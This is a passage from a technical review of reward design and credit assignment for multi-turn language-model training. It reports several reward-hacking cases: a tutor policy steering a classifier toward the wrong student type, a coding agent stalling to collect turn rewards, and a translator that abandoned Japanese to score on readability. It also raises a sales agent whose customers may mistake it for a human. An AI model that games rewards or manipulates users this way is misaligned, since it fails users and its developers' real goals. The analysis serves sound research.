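Aₜ = 0.5 × (Rₜ − mean at turn t)/(standard deviation at turn t) + 0.5 × (rₜ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

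This avoids extra rollouts, but it compares replies given to users in different states. Without discounting, Rₜ equals the distance just before the reply minus the final distance. A rollout that upset the user early therefore has more distance left to recover, and its later replies can get more credit for equally good work. Each group also has only four rollouts. If only one reaches turn 14, its return equals the mean and the delayed part of the advantage is zero.

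All the methods compared below used the same judge, turn rewards, prompts and number of rollouts. GRPO added up the turn rewards and gave every reply the same advantage. The version of REINFORCE++ shown used only each reply's immediate reward, which it compared with the whole training batch. The scores are from EMPA, a test of long support conversations.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, summed rewards | REINFORCE++, immediate rewards | MICA |
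|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain over GRPO came from crediting each turn separately, and a smaller part came from the delayed signal. In an ablation, the immediate signal alone scored 50.8, the delayed signal alone 54.5, and both together 58.2. The paper's comparison with commercial models is less fair, since those models were not trained in the EMPA environment.

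MICA's main computational burden is judging. For the two smaller models, judging the rollouts of one training step took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips with the default judge. Replacing this judge with either of two other language models changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. The score therefore depends little on which of the three judges is used, but all three could share an error. EMPA also uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both the user and the judge.

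Raising the weight on the delayed part from 0 to 1 also lengthened the average conversation from about 27 turns to 32, out of the 45 that EMPA allows. Zhang and colleagues regard this as desirable, because support takes time. But the policy passed the most cases at weights between 0.5 and 0.7, where conversations were shorter on average than at a weight of 1.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* rewards a turn by how much it raises the probability the policy assigns to the correct solution, so it needs no judge. The method requires a known solution, so it suits tasks such as finding out what a customer needs but not emotional support.

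### Inferring turn rewards from the final score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use the final score alone. They train a second language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of the policy, and compare it with a frozen reference model, π_ref. The score of reply k adds up the log-ratios of its tokens:

Sₖ = Σ β log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token))

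Training adjusts π_φ so that σ(S₁ + … + S_T) matches the outcome R, which lies between 0 and 1. Text that often appears in successful conversations becomes more probable under π_φ than under π_ref, so it gets a positive score. The scores of single tokens fluctuated widely during training, even for words like "please", but their sums over whole replies stabilized quickly.

The overall scale of these sums still drifted, so a normalised version of the method, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide up R:

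reward for reply k = R × exp(Sₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/η)

With η = 1, scores of 2, 0 and 1 for three replies give shares of about 67%, 9% and 24%. A very small η gives the whole reward to the highest-scoring reply, and a very large one divides it equally. No share is negative, but a weak reply can still get a negative advantage because GRPO and RLOO compare it with replies at the same turn in other rollouts. If the conversation fails and R is 0, every reply gets 0, even a question that was exactly right.

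Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a simulated user on maths tutoring, document writing and medical consultation. Within each column of the table, the algorithm and the outcome reward are the same, and only the division of the score differs. The figures are accuracy for maths, overlap with a target document for writing, and a judge's score for medicine.

| Division of the score | Maths, RLOO | Maths, GRPO | Writing, RLOO | Writing, GRPO | Medicine, RLOO | Medicine, GRPO |
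|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every reply | 29.1 | 26.4 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 26.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Shares set by an LLM judge | 28.9 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| Token by token | 29.8 | 30.2 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO scored best in every column, though it barely beat the judge in two. Random shares did about as well as equal credit in maths and writing, so it isn't enough for the replies to have different rewards. PPO with a learned value model scored only 58.4 in medicine, and 62.4 when it also used Norm-ITPO's rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's weak results to the difficulty of predicting outcomes when users vary so much. Jiang and colleagues expect the same variation to cause trouble for a learned Q.

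Three human experts also picked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of these 64 choices and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, while guessing would match about 16. The training comparison used a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B, because a commercial model would have been too slow and expensive. The table therefore doesn't show whether inferred shares, which beat that judge's, would also beat a stronger judge's.

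### Equal, discounted and transformed turn rewards

Turn rewards don't always improve on equal credit. In the UserRL environments, Qian and colleagues had a reward rₜ for progress at each turn and tried several ways of passing it to the replies:

- *Naive*: each reply gets rₜ unchanged.
- *Equalized*: every reply in a conversation gets the same reward, as in ordinary GRPO.
- *Reward-to-go*: each reply gets the discounted sum of rewards from its turn onwards.
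- *Exponential mapping*: each reply gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−k·rₜ))/(1 − e^(−k)), which turns a reward of 0 into 0.5 and leaves a reward of 1 unchanged.

GRPO also needs a score for the whole conversation. This was either the plain sum of the turn rewards or a discounted sum that gives more weight to early progress. Training collapsed with the naive version because most turns had a reward of zero. The table gives the other results, averaged over eight environments.

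| Turn rewards | Conversation score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equalized | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The first three rows differ only in the turn rewards, and their averages differ by at most 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.031 for the larger. The first and last rows differ only in the conversation score, and their averages differ by about 0.06 for both models. This supports Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the conversation score matters more, but the averages have no error bars and the effect of the turn rewards isn't negligible. In a test that didn't compare the reward schemes, people replaced the simulated user in two of the guessing games. The best policies did better than before, partly because people gave more generous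 hints.

Equal credit did best in UserRL and worst in MICA's comparison, probably because the turn rewards measured different things. In one UserRL game, the policy has to guess what the user is thinking of. A question that rules out half the possibilities gets no reward, so exponential mapping gives it 0.5, the same as a useless question. MICA's judge assesses every reply, so a helpful one is more likely to get a reward immediately. The reward-to-go versions also differ. UserRL compares each reply's remaining reward with the scores of whole conversations, which favours replies shortly before a success over earlier ones that made it possible. MICA compares replies only with others at the same turn.

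## Designed turn rewards and when they change the best policy

Turn rewards make credit assignment easier, but they also count towards the return that training maximises, so they can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, gives the example of a simulated bicycle meant to ride to a goal. Its developers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The trained system rode in circles, because part of every circle brought it closer. Similarly, a trip planner that gets a bonus for every question can collect more reward by continuing to ask questions.

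In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced several failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them.

### Shaping rewards that cancel

Let φ be a fixed function that gives every history a number, its *potential*. For the trip planner, φ could be the share of four necessary facts (destination, dates, budget and number of travellers) that the user has stated so far. Write s₀ for the history before the first reply, and s_T for the history when the conversation ends after T replies. The shaping reward for moving from history s to the next history s′ is

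F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

For a conversation with three replies, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens for any number of replies:

total shaping reward = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect φ(s₀), because it hasn't written anything yet. If φ(s_T) is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every conversation with the same opening by the same amount. This preserves the full ranking of policies, which is useful because training a language model rarely reaches the best one. Shaping also preserves the ranking when developers subtract a KL penalty.

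The table shows two invented conversations with γ = 1. The user states the destination in their first message, and the potential drops to zero when the conversation ends.

| | Start | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first: potential | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | |
| Ask first: shaping reward | | +0.25 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Plan at once: potential | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | |
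| Plan at once: shaping reward | | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The planner gets a reward as soon as it learns something, but it loses all of these rewards at the last step. Whether asking was worthwhile then depends on the other rewards, such as a score for the finished itinerary.

Rewards with a constant total can still help, because they arrive at different times. Suppose the algorithm credits each reply with the discounted sum of rewards from its own turn onwards. With a final potential of zero, shaping changes this sum from Gₜ to Gₜ − φ(sₜ), where sₜ is the history before the reply. A reply that follows a history with a higher potential therefore has to lead to a better result to earn the same credit. If φ equals the value of each history, the difference is the advantage.

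Shaping has no such benefit with the equal credit of ordinary GRPO. It adds −φ(s₀) to the score of every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes this term, so the updates are the same as without shaping.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a Q-value learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

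Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless developers know more about the task, any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials may make an inferior policy the best one. This doesn't necessarily happen in every task, so a bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular chatbot. Many designed rewards are meant to change the best policy, such as a penalty for long replies when developers want shorter ones. The theorem is relevant when developers add a turn reward only to help the policy reach a high conversation score.

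### Why the last potential matters

In the table, the potential falls to zero at the end even though the planner still knows all four facts. A developer who simply computed φ for the finished conversation would leave out this drop. The total shaping reward would then be 0.75 for asking first and 0 for planning at once.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more extreme example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. The starting potential is zero, so the two shaped rewards are

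100 + 10γ and 1,000γ

The worthless ending has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. In a conversation, for example, the assistant could collect every detail about a trip and never book it.

Grześ had previously suggested setting the last shaping *reward* to zero, but found that this doesn't solve the problem. The potential before the last step then remains in the total:

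γ^(T−1) φ(s_(T−1)) − φ(s₀)

For the trip planner, the total for asking first would still be 0.75. The last *potential* must be zero, so the last shaping reward is −φ(s_(T−1)).

If γ is 1, the final potential can be any number, as long as it is the same for every ending. Language model training commonly uses γ = 1 because the generated sequences have a finite length, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). With γ below 1, a shared final potential is safe only if it is zero or all conversations have the same number of turns. At γ = 0.95, a final potential of 1 adds 0.81 to a four-turn conversation but only 0.60 to a ten-turn one, so it favours stopping early.

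The rule also applies when the training software cuts a conversation off at a turn limit. As Grześ points out, a state needs a potential of zero only in rollouts that stop there, so the same history can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue.

In a conversation, the user's preferences are hidden, which complicates shaping. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, extended shaping to hidden states by defining the potential on a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. They wanted to help a system that plans only a few steps ahead, where the potential at the last planned step can stand in for later rewards. Grześ notes that their proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged applies only as the planning horizon approaches infinity. A finished conversation has no later rewards for the final potential to stand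 in for, so that reason for keeping it doesn't apply.

### A reward for learning about the student

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used beliefs about a user as a turn reward. One of their tasks was Education Dialogue, the simulated tutoring environment in which the teacher doesn't know how the student prefers to learn. They divided students into those who prefer stories and those who prefer hands-on work.

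Training used four language models. The policy played the teacher, a fixed model played the student, and a fixed conversation reward model scored the finished dialogue. After each exchange, a classifier read the conversation so far and estimated the probability that the student belonged to each type. The training software had assigned the student's type, so it could compare the estimate with the true type.

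Wan and colleagues added a turn reward partly to ease credit assignment. They were also concerned that a policy could score fairly well on average by serving the most common type of user, and then stop exploring ways to serve the others.

They tested six turn rewards. Here, bₜ(u) is the probability the classifier gives to the true type u after turn t, which they call accuracy, and K is the number of types. Entropy, H, measures the classifier's uncertainty and is highest when the classifier gives every type the same probability.

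| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Acc | bₜ₊₁(u) − 1/K | High accuracy |
| DiffAcc | γbₜ₊₁(u) − bₜ(u) | A rise in accuracy |
| DiffLogAcc | γ log bₜ₊₁(u) − log bₜ(u) | A rise in the logarithm of accuracy |
| Ent | log K − H(bₜ₊₁) | High confidence |
| DiffEnt | H(bₜ) − γH(bₜ₊₁) | A rise in confidence |
| InfoGain | KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ bₜ) | Any change in the classifier's estimate |

The three turn rewards whose names begin with "Diff" are potential-based. DiffEnt uses −H as its potential, so the potential rises as the classifier becomes more confident. The conversation score had a weight of 1 and the turn reward a weight of 9. Conversations had at most ten turns, and γ was 0.95.

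The baseline was multi-turn RLHF with the conversation reward model alone. The researchers used Gemini to compare pairs of conversations, once for how well the teacher adapted to the student's true preference and once for overall quality. All three accuracy-based rewards (Acc, DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc) produced significantly better personalisation than the baseline. The results for quality were more mixed. The potential-based rewards generally lowered quality less than the others, but Gemini rated DiffLogAcc's conversations significantly higher than those of the baseline and every other curiosity reward.

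In their other task, the policy was a health adviser that had to recommend an exercise strategy at the end of a conversation. It got a reward only if the strategy suited the user's profile.

| Training | Correct recommendations (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 54.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 68.5 |
| Best curiosity reward added | 87.5 |

The baseline also did worse with new users than with users from its training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and specific strategies, while the curiosity rewards taught the policy to ask questions that distinguish types of user. Both tasks used simulated users, and the exercise task suits the method especially well because success depends entirely on personalisation.

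### Paying for accuracy every turn

Acc rewards the teacher again at every later turn for accuracy already gained. Suppose there are two types of student and the classifier's accuracy starts at 0.5. The teacher's first question raises it to 0.9, the next exchange raises it to 0.95, and it stays there. For simplicity, let γ = 1 for now.

A four-turn conversation with accuracies of 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 earns 0.4 + 3 × 0.45 = 1.75 under Acc. That calculation treats 0.95 as the accuracy from the second turn on. Six more turns, in which the teacher finds out nothing new, add 0.45 each:

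| Turn reward | Four turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy minus 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.45 |
| Change in accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Acc therefore gives the teacher an incentive to prolong the conversation. Discounting reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.95, Acc totals about 1.62 over four turns and 3.56 over ten. With Acc's weight of 9, the six extra turns add about 17.5 points, which would offset a loss of the same size in the conversation score, whose weight is only 1.

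Subtracting 0.5 gives the teacher zero reward while the classifier does no better than chance, but a teacher with an accurate classifier still gains reward from every extra turn. Subtracting 1 instead would make every turn reward zero or negative, so the policy could gain by ending conversations early. When the policy can affect the number of turns, even adding a constant to each turn reward can change which policy is best.

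InfoGain has a different weakness because it rewards a change in the classifier's estimate in either direction, much as the bicycle could earn a reward again after riding away from the goal. Moving the estimate from 50% to 90% earns 0.37, and moving it back to 50% earns another 0.51. The teacher could collect 0.88 for a round trip that leaves the estimate where it started. Under DiffAcc with γ = 1, the same round trip earns 0.4 and then loses it.

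### Paying for confidence

Entropy measures how certain the classifier is, regardless of whether it is right. Wan and colleagues found that policies trained on entropy-based rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one example, the student had said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on work. They call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the policy leading the classifier to label the student as a particular type.

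The policy can do this because the classifier reads the conversation that the teacher helps to write. A lesson full of experiments resembles a lesson with a hands-on student, especially if the simulated student goes along with it. For a student who actually prefers stories, the payments for one turn are as follows:

| Classifier's estimate | Ent | Acc |
|---|---|---|
| 50% stories, 50% hands-on | 0 | 0 |
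| 95% stories | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 95% hands-on | 0.49 | −0.45 |

Under Ent, steering the classifier towards the wrong type earns as much as finding out the right one, and may take less effort. Under Acc, steering every student towards hands-on work earns 0.45 with half of them and loses 0.45 with the other half, for an average of zero. To do well with both halves, the teacher has to produce different conversations for different students. It doesn't know their types in advance, so the differences have to come from what the students write.

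This protection is weaker when one type is much more common. Suppose 80% of students prefer hands-on work. The next table compares three situations. In the first, the classifier assigns every student an 80% probability of preferring hands-on work. In the second, the teacher's steering raises that probability to 95% for every student. In the third, the teacher finds out each student's real preference, and the classifier assigns that preference a 95% probability.

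| Situation | Average accuracy | Average log accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same 80% estimate for everyone | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| Steering everyone to 95% hands-on | 0.77 | −0.64 |
| Finding out each preference | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Finding out is best by either measure. If a teacher can't find out, steering everyone towards the majority raises average accuracy from 0.68 to 0.77 but lowers the average logarithm, because the logarithm is very low when the classifier is confidently wrong. DiffLogAcc therefore encourages this steering less than DiffAcc does. This might have contributed to DiffLogAcc's better conversation quality, but the comparison between the two rewards doesn't isolate the cause.

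A reward based on a student's true type also needs a correct label for that type. Real students, unlike simulated ones, don't come with this label, and they may prefer different methods for different topics. Wan and colleagues assume that the type stays fixed throughout the conversation, so if a student discovers during the lesson that experiments are more useful than stories, the training software still treats the original preference as correct. Influencing real users also raises problems that labels for simulated types can't settle.

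### Does the theorem cover the curiosity rewards?

Wan and colleagues appeal to potential-based shaping to argue that their three "Diff" rewards leave the best policy unchanged and may make it easier to learn. Their July 2025 revision includes γ in the differences, as the shaping theorem requires, but doesn't set the final potential to zero.

For DiffAcc, the cancelling terms therefore leave

9 × [γ^T b_T(u) − b₀(u)]

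where b_T(u) is the classifier's accuracy at the end of the conversation. The conversation score R arrives with the last reply, so its discount is γ^(T−1). Putting the two parts together gives a total return of

γ^(T−1) × [R + 8.55 × b_T(u)] − 9b₀(u)

The 8.55 is 9 times the discount of 0.95. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, but the bracket does. Training with DiffAcc maximises the conversation score plus a large bonus for the classifier's final accuracy, so the best policy can change.

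Raising final accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95 adds a bonus of about 3.85 points inside the bracket. If R is an unscaled Bradley-Terry score, a difference of 3.85 corresponds to a predicted 98% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring conversation. The policy could accept a drop in R of almost that size to make the student's type obvious to the classifier, and still increase its total reward.

The leftover term also depends on the conversation's length. In the earlier example, the discounted total for DiffAcc is 0.27 after four turns and 0.07 after ten, before applying the weight of 9. Rewarding the change therefore removes the incentive to prolong the conversation, but with γ below 1 and no correction at the end, it adds a smaller incentive to finish early.

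The same calculation helps explain why steering appeared even under DiffEnt, which has the potential-based form. DiffEnt still leaves a bonus for the classifier's confidence at the end, and the teacher can earn it by making the classifier confident about the wrong type. With a final potential of zero, steering would bring no net gain from the shaping reward. The formula predicts the steering, but this doesn't prove that the nonzero final potential caused it, because a policy can also pick up a habit during training that it would lose with more training.

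The leftover bonus may also be the reason the method worked. In Education Dialogue, the conversation reward model wasn't given the student's type. The baseline policy exploited this with a blended style that Wan and colleagues call "role-playing video", which matched neither type but earned a high score. If the curiosity rewards had cancelled completely, the best policy would still have been the one that scored highest under that reward model, with no added incentive to adapt to each student. The bonus for final accuracy provides that incentive. The gains in personalisation are therefore weak evidence that shaping made the original goal easier to learn, and better evidence that the researchers had usefully changed the goal.

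The distinction matters less in the exercise task. The policy already had to identify the right strategy to earn the final reward, so a bonus for knowing the user mostly favoured the same behaviour as the original goal.

MICA's reward for emotional support has a related structure, but the reduction in the user's distance from having every need met was the whole reward, not an addition to another one. Reducing the final distance is the goal, so the reward has to include it. If Zhang, Sun and colleagues had set that distance to zero in every conversation, all undiscounted returns from the same starting point would have been equal and the policy would have had nothing to learn.

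Their difference also omits γ, although they discount the later rewards. For any potential φ, the total is then

γ^(T−1) φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) φ(s_(T−1))]

The last part is a reward proportional to the potential at every intermediate turn. At γ = 0.95, it is 5% of the potential before discounting. In MICA the potential is minus the distance, so this part is a small penalty for every turn that the user remains in need. That may be desirable in emotional support, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

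Two more training runs would show how much of the curiosity rewards' benefit comes from their timing. One would use DiffAcc with a final potential of zero, so that the rewards could help learning without changing the best policy. The other would omit the turn rewards and add 8.55 × b_T(u) to the conversation score at the end. This second setup has the same best policy as the version Wan and colleagues trained. If it did as well as theirs, the changed goal would explain the gains, and giving the rewards turn by turn would have added little.

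## Combining learned and designed rewards in one training signal

Designed turn rewards compete with the conversation score unless they cancel over the conversation. Developers usually combine the two in a weighted sum. For a conversation score R and a total D of the designed rewards, the policy maximises the average of

w_R × R + w_D × D

The weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in the other. The policy gains by giving up one point of R whenever it gets more than w_R/w_D points of D in return, and nothing in the sum limits how far this can go. Suppose R has a weight of 1 and the trip planner earns 0.2 for every reply under 300 words. A conversation with ten short replies earns 2 points from the bonus, so its total equals that of a conversation with no short replies that scores 2 points higher on R. If R is a Bradley-Terry score, the model predicts that a judge would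 pick the second conversation 88% of the time. Over twenty replies, the same bonus can make up for a drop of 4 in R. The weight of 9 in Wan and colleagues' curiosity study set a trade-off of this kind.

### Why scale matters

Under GRPO, a reward's effect on training depends on how much it varies between rollouts in the same group, so it can't be read from the nominal weight alone. A reward that is the same for every rollout in a group has no effect.

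Suppose the advantage from the whole conversation has a standard deviation of 10, the advantage from turn rewards has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. Dividing the sum by this number shrinks a typical conversation advantage from 10 to about 1 and a typical turn advantage from 1 to about 0.1. The division doesn't change the ten-to-one ratio between them, but it fixes the overall size of the update, so the policy learns little from the turn rewards.

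*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between one reward and the combined GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. In the example, this correlation is 0.995 for the conversation reward and 0.10 for the turn reward.

They also trained small language models to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A version of Llama trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred this model's output to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases.

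Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results:

A = (R₁ − mean of R₁)/(standard deviation of R₁) + (R₂ − mean of R₂)/(standard deviation of R₂)

The two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the total. The judge preferred the Llama model trained this way in 68.8% of cases.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula and add a final normalisation over the whole training batch. They point out that GRPO also loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. For example, when two rollouts are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests and one fails both, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the other passes one test or two. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when the other rollout passes both tests as when it passes one. On a tool-use benchmark, a small Qwen model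 trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

In one of their examples, Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to recover a training signal where GRPO has none, but it doesn't if the two rewards are weighted equally. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all three totals are 1 and GRPO has no signal. Because the second reward is one minus the first, the normalised rewards in GDPO also cancel exactly at equal weights, so developers still have to decide which reward matters more.

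Normalising each reward separately changes the exchange rates between rewards but doesn't remove them. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, one point of turn reward becomes worth ten points of conversation reward. The weights now apply to standard deviations instead of points, and standard deviations change during training, so the exchange rates change too. A developer who deliberately set a penalty of 10 for false promises and 1 for repetition would lose that distinction unless they restored it through the weights.

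### A sales agent with two advantages

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, published in March 2026, applies separate normalisation to sales conversations. Its method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), comes from researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and four universities. The agent talks to a simulated user with a persona, such as a sceptical or price-sensitive customer. The researchers fine-tuned the simulator on 10,000 real samples.

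The turn reward follows rules. A reply can earn up to 1 for its length:

exp(−(length − 30)²/(2σ²))

This reward equals 1 at 30 tokens and falls towards 0 for shorter and longer replies. A reply that breaks the rules on repetition and copying from sales scripts gets −2 instead. The researchers describe these as two separate faults, but their printed formula penalises only replies with both.

The reward for the whole session is

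R = α × (1 for a conversion, otherwise 0) − β × violations

An LLM judge decides whether the customer intends to buy, which counts as a conversion. Violations include prohibited terms and false promises. Training then has three steps:

1. Two value estimates predict the remaining turn rewards and the session reward. Comparing the predictions with the actual rewards gives each reply two advantages. The session advantage is simply the final reward minus the prediction before that reply.
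2. The software normalises the two advantages separately within each small batch.
3. It adds them with equal weights and updates the policy with PPO.

The table compares DuCA with other methods that start from the same supervised model. Compliance is 100 minus the violation score.

| Method | Conversion (%) | Compliance | Repetition across turns (%) | "Identity detection" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
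| Supervised training only | 22.23 | 59.11 | 35.87 | 10.59 |
| REINFORCE++, summed rewards | 21.51 | 61.32 | 30.17 | 9.99 |
| GRPO | 22.88 | 65.40 | 15.29 | 9.28 |
| GDPO | 22.51 | 68.53 | 17.22 | 8.41 |
| DuCA | 24.44 | 66.72 | 2.71 | 6.11 |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.13 | 64.09 | 1.68 | 7.35 |

DuCA's conversion rate is 1.56 points above GRPO's, a reported relative gain of 6.82%. Without separate normalisation, DuCA still gains 1.25 points over GRPO. GDPO, which also normalises each reward separately, scored higher than DuCA on compliance but converted slightly fewer customers than GRPO. Most of DuCA's gain in conversion therefore comes from something other than separate normalisation, perhaps the value estimates, which allow different credit for each reply.

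The results are reported without margins of error. At these conversion rates, a difference of 1.56 points would need about 6,000 test conversations per method to reach twice its standard error. The 0.31 points due to separate normalisation would need about 150,000.

The researchers also explain the problem in two conflicting ways. In their theoretical argument, they say that large, variable session rewards outweigh the turn rewards. When they discuss the results, they say that the turn rewards dilute the session signal. The repetition figures fit the second explanation better. If session rewards had been outweighing the repetition penalty, removing separate normalisation should have increased repetition, but it fell from 2.71% to 1.68%.

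All the customers in these tests were simulated. The reported correlation between simulated and real conversion rates is 0.97 across 50 combinations of product category and persona. This is good evidence that the simulator reflects which products are easy to sell, but it doesn't show that a sales policy that does better than another with simulated customers would also do better with real ones.

### What "identity detection" measures

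The researchers present the drop in the identity detection rate, from 8.41% under GDPO to 6.11%, as a sign of more professional conversations. They never define the measure, but its name and their remarks about robotic replies suggest that it is the share of conversations in which the customer recognises the agent as a machine.

If so, a lower rate is not clearly an improvement. The agent may have become less clumsy, or more customers may believe they are talking to a person when they decide whether to buy. The rate is not one of the listed rewards, but penalties for repetition and copied scripts could reduce it indirectly. The compliance score covers prohibited terms and false promises, and its description doesn't mention disclosure.

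*FEND* (2026), a paper on identifying who or what has answered an automated call, notes that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's B.O.T. Act require automated callers to identify themselves. If an agent says in its first message that it is automated, the customer doesn't have to work this out. Developers could then measure robotic phrasing directly, without counting it as a success when a customer mistakes the agent for a human.

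### Paying a designed reward only after a good outcome

A *gate* stops the policy from collecting a designed reward when the conversation has gone badly:

gated reward = D if R ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on software repair, where a small model sends commands to a computer and reads the results over many turns. This is not open dialogue, and a program can check the outcome. The outcome reward was 10 for a fix that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for submitting no change and −2 for never submitting. The model could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for correct formatting, a successful tool call and the choice of tool.

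When Sun and colleagues simply added the rewards together, the policy learned to repeat a text search until it reached the turn limit. Submitting ends the run, so the policy could earn more turn rewards by not submitting, and five valid turns were enough to offset the 2-point penalty. In the gated version, a run earned turn rewards only if the policy submitted a change to the code.

| Training | Submitted (%) | Submitted a change (%) | Solved (%) |
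|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Summed rewards, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

The gate prevented the collapse but didn't help the model solve more problems. After 75 steps, about three-quarters of its submissions contained no change. These earned no turn rewards, so the model had probably learned to submit mainly because submitting scored −1 instead of −2.

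The gate's threshold also matters. The model improved more slowly when the gate opened only for solved problems than when it opened for any submission, because the model almost never solved a problem. However, a looser gate is easier to open without doing useful work. Choosing a threshold is even harder for a conversation reward model, because its scores have no natural pass mark.

Gates, which give one reward only when a condition is met, can also prioritise one goal over another when changing the rewards' weights has little effect. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct maths answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to stay within the limit much more easily than it learned to answer correctly. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage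 points. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers.

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With both algorithms, adding the gate improved accuracy but led to more overlong answers. Only GDPO with the gate was more accurate than the original model.

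Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, added a bonus to encourage a model to try varied solutions to maths problems. When they gave the bonus to all answers, the model wrote extremely long ones and its accuracy fell. A length penalty controlled the length but didn't restore the accuracy. Gating the bonus so that only correct answers received it avoided both problems, since every correct answer then received a higher reward than every wrong one.

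Hu and colleagues' bonus can change the best policy because its final potential is nonzero, although they also present it as potential-based shaping. The curiosity rewards for learning about a student have a nonzero final potential too.

### Multiplying by the outcome

A developer can also multiply each turn reward by the outcome:

reward for turn t = qₜ × R

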